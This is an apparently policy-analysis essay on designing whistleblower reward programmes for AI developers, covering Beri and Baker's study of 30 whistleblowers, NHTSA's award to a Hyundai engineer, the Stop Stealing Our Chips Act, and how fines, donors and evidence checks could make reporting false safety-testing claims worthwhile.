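Rewarding people who expose breaches of laws like SB 53 would require a new programme, and Beri and Baker have proposed one. They knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. *Silicon Sentinels* (2025), a law review article by Green-Lowe, Fehrenbach and Reddish, is about protecting whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch cite it to support their point that outsiders rarely understand AI companies' technology or culture.

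### Thirty whistleblowers and ten recommendations

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields.

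Whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as noble, so Beri filled in the fields on motive by comparing several people's accounts of each case. Beri also compared the whistleblower's incentives with those of others, such as colleagues who had kept quiet. When there was little evidence, Beri marked the motive as unclear. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts unclear cases as "no" and the higher figure counts them as "yes".

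| Finding | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | 87–100% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% does not show that money matters little. The 87% also deserves some caution, because Beri assembled the dataset alone, whereas Dyck and colleagues had at least two people classify each fraud independently.

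The sample's bias towards famous and successful whistleblowers probably helps explain why so few sought anonymity. It could also affect the findings on motive. Beri and Baker point out that Kesselheim and colleagues also found mostly moral motives among drug-company whistleblowers. But all of those whistleblowers had received money from successful suits, so the agreement between the two studies is weak evidence about people who failed or never came forward.

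The paper ends with ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of the sanction.
2. Set sanctions high enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Use cybersecurity measures to protect whistleblowers' identities.
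7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider adding a body that advises potential whistleblowers.

The 30 cases support some of these measures better than others. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 13 of the whistleblowers, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act. These are good reasons to protect whistleblowers and hire enough staff. None of the cases tests mandatory training or endorsements. The argument for payment comes mostly from the economic models and experiments that the paper cites.

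Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of sanctions than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the sanctions are very large. They advise against starting with an extreme version, because companies could use a very generous programme as an excuse to resist audits. They suggest the programme could begin with a few laws and cover more over time.

### A car engineer's $24 million

The closest existing model for rewarding reports about unsafe technology is in the car industry. In 2015 Congress allowed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to pay whistleblowers up to 30% of the money it collects.

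Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told NHTSA in 2016 that the company was failing to fix a design flaw in one of its engines, according to Claims Journal (2021). In November 2020 NHTSA announced penalties totalling $210 million against Hyundai and its affiliate Kia, after concluding that they had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and given the agency inaccurate information about serious engine defects. A year later it awarded Kim more than $24 million, the largest share the law allowed. This was the agency's first whistleblower award.

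Part of this case closely resembles a false process claim, since the companies misreported safety information that outsiders couldn't easily check. But a skipped AI test might leave no evidence except a missing log, while engines that fail on the road leave evidence of their own.

Kim's award was 30% of the $81 million the government collected in cash. The award could have been as high as $63 million if the law had counted the full $210 million. The settlement also required Hyundai to invest in a testing laboratory and in analysing safety data, but NHTSA doesn't count such spending when it calculates an award. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the whistleblower law firm, objected that this lets the agency shrink an award by choosing a different kind of penalty. NHTSA replied in the Federal Register (2024) that it doesn't collect this money, and that the spending can help a company comply with the law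 in future.

An AI programme would face the same choice. Suppose a developer agrees to a $100 million settlement, paying $40 million in cash and spending $60 million on repeating its tests and improving its monitoring. The public may be safer than under an all-cash settlement, but if awards are capped at 30% of the cash, the largest possible award falls from $30 million to $12 million. A better rule would calculate the award from the full $100 million and pay it out of the cash.

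The car programme covers defects and violations likely to cause an "unreasonable risk of death or serious physical injury". That standard suits AI safety better than the SEC's concern with investors' money, but it could exclude the 300-hour case. The specialists found no dangerous ability in the 60 hours they worked, and the developer would argue that skipping the rest put nobody at risk. An AI law could avoid that argument by rewarding proof that a developer's statement was false, without requiring proof that its model was dangerous.

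NHTSA's detailed rules took effect only in January 2025, nine years after Congress created the programme. Kim's award shows that an agency can pay whistleblowers before it has settled every procedure.

### Rewards for exposing chip smuggling

Congress is also considering rewards for people who expose illegal exports of AI chips, particularly to China. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025, and a House version followed that November. Mainoo and Mukhi (2026) explain in *Whistleblowing in Focus* that both bills would create a programme modelled on the SEC's.

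PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* summarises the House version of the bill. A whistleblower whose original information led the government to collect a fine of more than $1 million would receive 10–30% of it. People who reported together would share the award, and the money would come from a dedicated fund. The bill would also ban retaliation, let whistleblowers sue over it, and require an expedited review and a public website for tips.

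The Senate unanimously passed an amended version of the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but the full House hadn't voted by June. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, named three other chip bills that senators planned to add to the annual defence bill.

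The Act would not reward anyone for exposing a false safety claim. But the unanimous vote suggests that senators of both parties will support paying technology whistleblowers if the offence is clear and the fines already exist. It is also much simpler to determine whether a chip went to a forbidden country than whether an evaluator used "the strongest available methods".

The bill makes foreign citizens explicitly eligible for awards, which would also matter at AI developers because many of their employees are in the United States on work visas. But an award that arrives after five years won't help someone who has to leave the country within 60 days. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States offers to some people who help with criminal investigations.

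### When the fine is too small

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would give a whistleblower at most $300,000. If the programme copied the usual threshold of "more than $1 million", the whistleblower would get nothing. Raising the percentage wouldn't solve the problem, because even the entire fine is less than two years' pay at the $557,000 median that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic engineers.

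Fines based on turnover can make awards too large. If a developer had an annual turnover of $50 billion, the EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion. A programme that paid whistleblowers 10–30% of that would award $150–450 million.

The table applies several remedies to the earlier example, in which a report has a 5% chance of success and the employee has a 60% chance of losing $3 million through retaliation. The table leaves out the threshold, and assumes that equity makes up half the loss and that courts always restore that equity.

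| Design | Expected reward | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, 30% share | $15,000 | $1.8 million |
| $10 million fine, 30% share | $150,000 | $1.8 million |
| Guaranteed minimum award of $2 million | $100,000 | $1.8 million |
| $1 million fine, 30% share, lost equity restored | $15,000 | $0.9 million |
| $1 million fine, 30% share, donors cover half the loss | $15,000 | $0.9 million |
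| $1.5 billion fine, 10% share | $7.5 million | $1.8 million |

Only the turnover-based fine makes reporting worthwhile by itself. If the whistleblower received 30% of the fine, $120 million would be enough, or 0.24% of the assumed turnover. A regulator could therefore impose far less than the maximum and still support a useful reward.

The programme could also cap its awards. At a 5% chance of success, an award of $36 million would match the expected loss, so paying $450 million would be hard to justify. A cap might also discourage managers from hiding information from staff, which they do in Nan and Zheng's model when rewards are very high.

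The $10 million fine in the table was SB 53's maximum before the late changes. It would have produced a sizeable award of $3 million, but only for the few whistleblowers whose reports succeeded.

A guaranteed minimum award is most useful when a report is likely to succeed. If the agency could act on half of the true reports it received, a $2 million minimum would be worth an average of $1 million to the employee, and restoring lost equity would make the gain slightly larger than the expected loss. A $1 million fine wouldn't cover a $2 million award, so the rest of the money would have to come from elsewhere. A leading developer seems very unlikely to create a safety scandal by staging a violation for $1 million, so the minimum could apply only to large companies.

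Restoring lost equity matches each person's actual loss, unlike a percentage of a fine, but it helps only employees who can prove retaliation. Ganz and Koch also propose fining companies that retaliate, in proportion to their revenue, and ideally giving the fine to the employee. A fine of 0.1% on revenue of $5 billion would be $5 million, more than the total loss in the worked example. Because a large company can treat a payout as a cost of doing business, Ganz and Koch also want criminal penalties for the managers responsible.

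### Help from private donors

Donors could support whistleblowers without waiting for Congress. After Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing OpenAI's exit terms, one suggestion was to offer whistleblowers half of what they lose. Another was an annual prize of perhaps $100,000 for people in AI who had made personal sacrifices to keep their integrity.

In the worked example, donors who covered half the loss would pay $1.5 million to each employee who suffered retaliation. If ten people came forward in a year and six suffered retaliation, the total would be $9 million. A foundation could afford that, but the total could be far higher if a few of the six were senior researchers with large shareholdings.

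Private support doesn't depend on a sanction, so it could help someone who warns about a danger that involves no lawbreaking, or whose true report the authorities ignore. It could also arrive within weeks, while a reward from the SEC usually takes years. An annual prize is less useful to someone deciding whether to report, because a panel chooses the winner afterwards and most candidates get nothing.

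A donor who compensates a whistleblower immediately may pay for a loss that never happens. OpenAI, for example, soon promised not to enforce its terms, so Kokotajlo probably never suffered the loss. Donors could avoid this problem by offering a loan, to be repaid if the whistleblower's shares are restored. If a developer's critics paid the whistleblower, the developer could also dismiss the report as their work. Donors could reduce that risk by publishing their rules in advance and having an independent panel make each decision.

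Donors would also need to guard against false reports, since this kind of payment doesn't require the authorities to uphold the accusation. Covering only half the loss helps, because someone who invents a story still loses the other half. But an employee who already expected to be fired for poor work might lose little by accusing the company first. The panel would need to see some evidence, such as a dated message or a log identifier, before promising any money.

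### Safety staff and outside evaluators

The people most likely to know that a process claim is false are often those responsible for preventing false claims. The SEC generally excludes compliance staff from awards, but the False Claims Act has no equivalent rule. Beri and Baker suggest that some people, such as auditors, may need smaller rewards because they already have significant incentives to find and report wrongdoing.

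That reasoning is weaker for auditors who depend on the company they audit, as the lost clients in Dyck and colleagues' study suggest. There are few AI developers, so an outside firm that tests their models could lose a large part of its business by losing one client.

If evaluators could earn millions by reporting a client, they might hide a problem from the client and report it to the government for the reward. A programme could prevent this by making them eligible only after they had given the developer their true findings in writing, which would give the developer a fair chance to publish the right information. For example, if an evaluation firm told a developer that it had done 60 hours of testing and the developer then claimed 300 in public, the firm's staff could claim a reward.

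The same rule would work for the developer's own safety staff, although those who feared retaliation would need an exception. The SEC's 120-day wait would be too long for them. A shorter wait that ended when the developer published the claim would let an evaluator report it before many people had used the model.

A programme also has to decide whether to reward people who took part in the wrongdoing. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were complicit in some way. In the 300-hour case, the manager who approved the shorter schedule might be the best witness, so excluding everyone involved would be a mistake. The SEC reduces awards to such people, which seems better, though a programme could perhaps exclude whoever planned the deception.

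### Checking reports without spreading secrets

A reward programme for AI would need specialists who can read evaluation logs. If the office received 200 tips a year and each took a specialist two weeks to assess, it would need about nine specialists working full-time. At the median pay for Anthropic's engineers, their salaries would total about $5 million a year, and covering them would take five maximum fines under SB 53. Government salaries are lower, but that makes it harder to hire the specialists.

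The office could save time by checking the simplest claims first. A junior investigator can compare the model version in a published report with the one in the log. Specialists could then concentrate on questions of method, on which competent people might disagree. Specialists would have to stay out of cases involving a former employer, and such conflicts could be common in a small industry.

Employees may need expert advice before they report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. Beri and Baker's proposed advice body could work similarly. It might tell the log engineer that a difference of 240 hours is worth reporting, or that the missing hours are probably in another team's log.

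Companies will worry that reports could expose their trade secrets. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes between reports to an employer, a government body and the public. A programme can protect most secrets by paying only for reports to the government, as the SEC does. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), recommend a designated office or hotline for AI disclosures, partly because companies could then trust the government to handle their information securely.

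An office that held logs and security details from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies, so it should collect as little as possible. A whistleblower could identify a log and its date without copying it, and the office could order the developer to preserve it. Investigators could then read the log on the company's premises and take away only the page that showed a false number.

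The office should also publish anonymised figures on the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took, as Ganz and Koch want authorities to do. The figures would help employees judge whether a report was likely to achieve anything, which many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted.

### Rewards that grow with delay

A reward set as a percentage of the fine can tempt people to wait until the fine is larger. Suppose a developer repeats the false 300-hour claim in four quarterly reports, and a court treats each report as a separate $1 million violation. An engineer could earn up to $300,000 by reporting the first, or up to $1.2 million by waiting for all four.

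Lowering the share for late reports doesn't fully remove the incentive to wait. Even if the share fell from 30% to 10%, the patient engineer would get $400,000. A threshold of "more than $1 million" makes the problem worse, because the engineer would earn nothing by speaking up after the first false report but could earn $600,000 by waiting for the second. A programme for AI should therefore either have no threshold or count the violations that an early report prevented.

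Turnover-based fines make waiting less tempting, because they don't automatically grow each time the company repeats a claim. Paying only the first person to report would also help if several people knew, since anyone who waited could lose the whole award. But this rule would discourage colleagues from supporting each other, so the programme could let people who report together share the award, as the chip bill would.

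At least two-thirds of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, even though the wrongdoing was usually still happening. Most of them had no reward to wait for, so their timing is weak evidence of how long people would wait if a potential reward were growing. A year is also long enough for an AI developer to replace the model that the false claim described.

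### Tests that few people see

Every design so far assumes that some person knows the claim is false. AI systems now do a growing share of the work at leading developers, including safety research, so fewer people may see how a test was run. Neither Beri and Baker nor Ganz and Koch consider how this would affect whistleblowing.

Using AI agents for safety testing could greatly reduce the chance that someone reports a false claim. If five people know about the claim and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If AI agents run the test and write the report, and only one person reads the logs, the chance falls to 10%. The company would also find it easier to identify that person and cheaper to buy their silence.

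Automation may also produce better evidence. An AI agent can record every step it takes, while a human tester may leave only a few notes. The log engineer could then prove the falsehood more easily, if the company kept the records and someone had a reason to look at them.

Lawmakers could require developers to keep test logs for several years and to have a named employee check each published result against the logs and sign it. This would ensure at least one human witness and make it harder for a company to say later that nobody had known the result was wrong. However, the person who signed would be taking a legal risk and might become less willing to report a mistake discovered afterwards. Reducing the penalty for people who promptly corrected their own statements would help.

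### Whether rewards should wait for clearer duties

Some experts would put clear rules for AI companies ahead of more help for whistleblowers. Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, argues in *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) that protecting them while giving up on regulating the technology is unfair and possibly dangerous. This would leave individuals to stop a heavily funded industry by themselves. She supports protection but says an effective system also needs clear regulation.

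The objection applies even more strongly to rewards because they depend on a violation. If the law is vague, employees may give up their careers for cases that fail, and an agency may spend its time on disputes over what counts as a good test.

Rewards for exposing broken safety commitments could also encourage companies to make vaguer promises, which are harder to prove false. LawAI raised a similar concern when it warned California against protecting only employees who report breaches of company policy, because companies would then have a reason to write weaker policies.

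Bullock and Arnold (2025) defend whistleblower protection because insiders are an important source of information whatever other powers the government has, and protecting them places little burden on companies. That is a good reason to protect insiders now, but it doesn't settle how to reward them when there is no fine. A better argument for starting rewards early is that developers' duty not to misstate their testing is already fairly clear. A developer that did 60 hours of testing shouldn't say it did 300, even if reasonable people disagree about how much a model needs. SB 53 already bans some false statements of this kind, so California could begin by rewarding people who expose them, and add rewards for reporting inadequate testing if the state ever sets a standard for it.

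Starting early would also give the office time to hire specialists and become known. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's programme began slowly, possibly because few people had heard of it.

To prevent vague claims, the same law could require all developers to publish which version of the model they tested, how many hours they spent testing it and what methods they used. An engineer with access to the testing logs could then check the published hours against them, whatever the company had promised.
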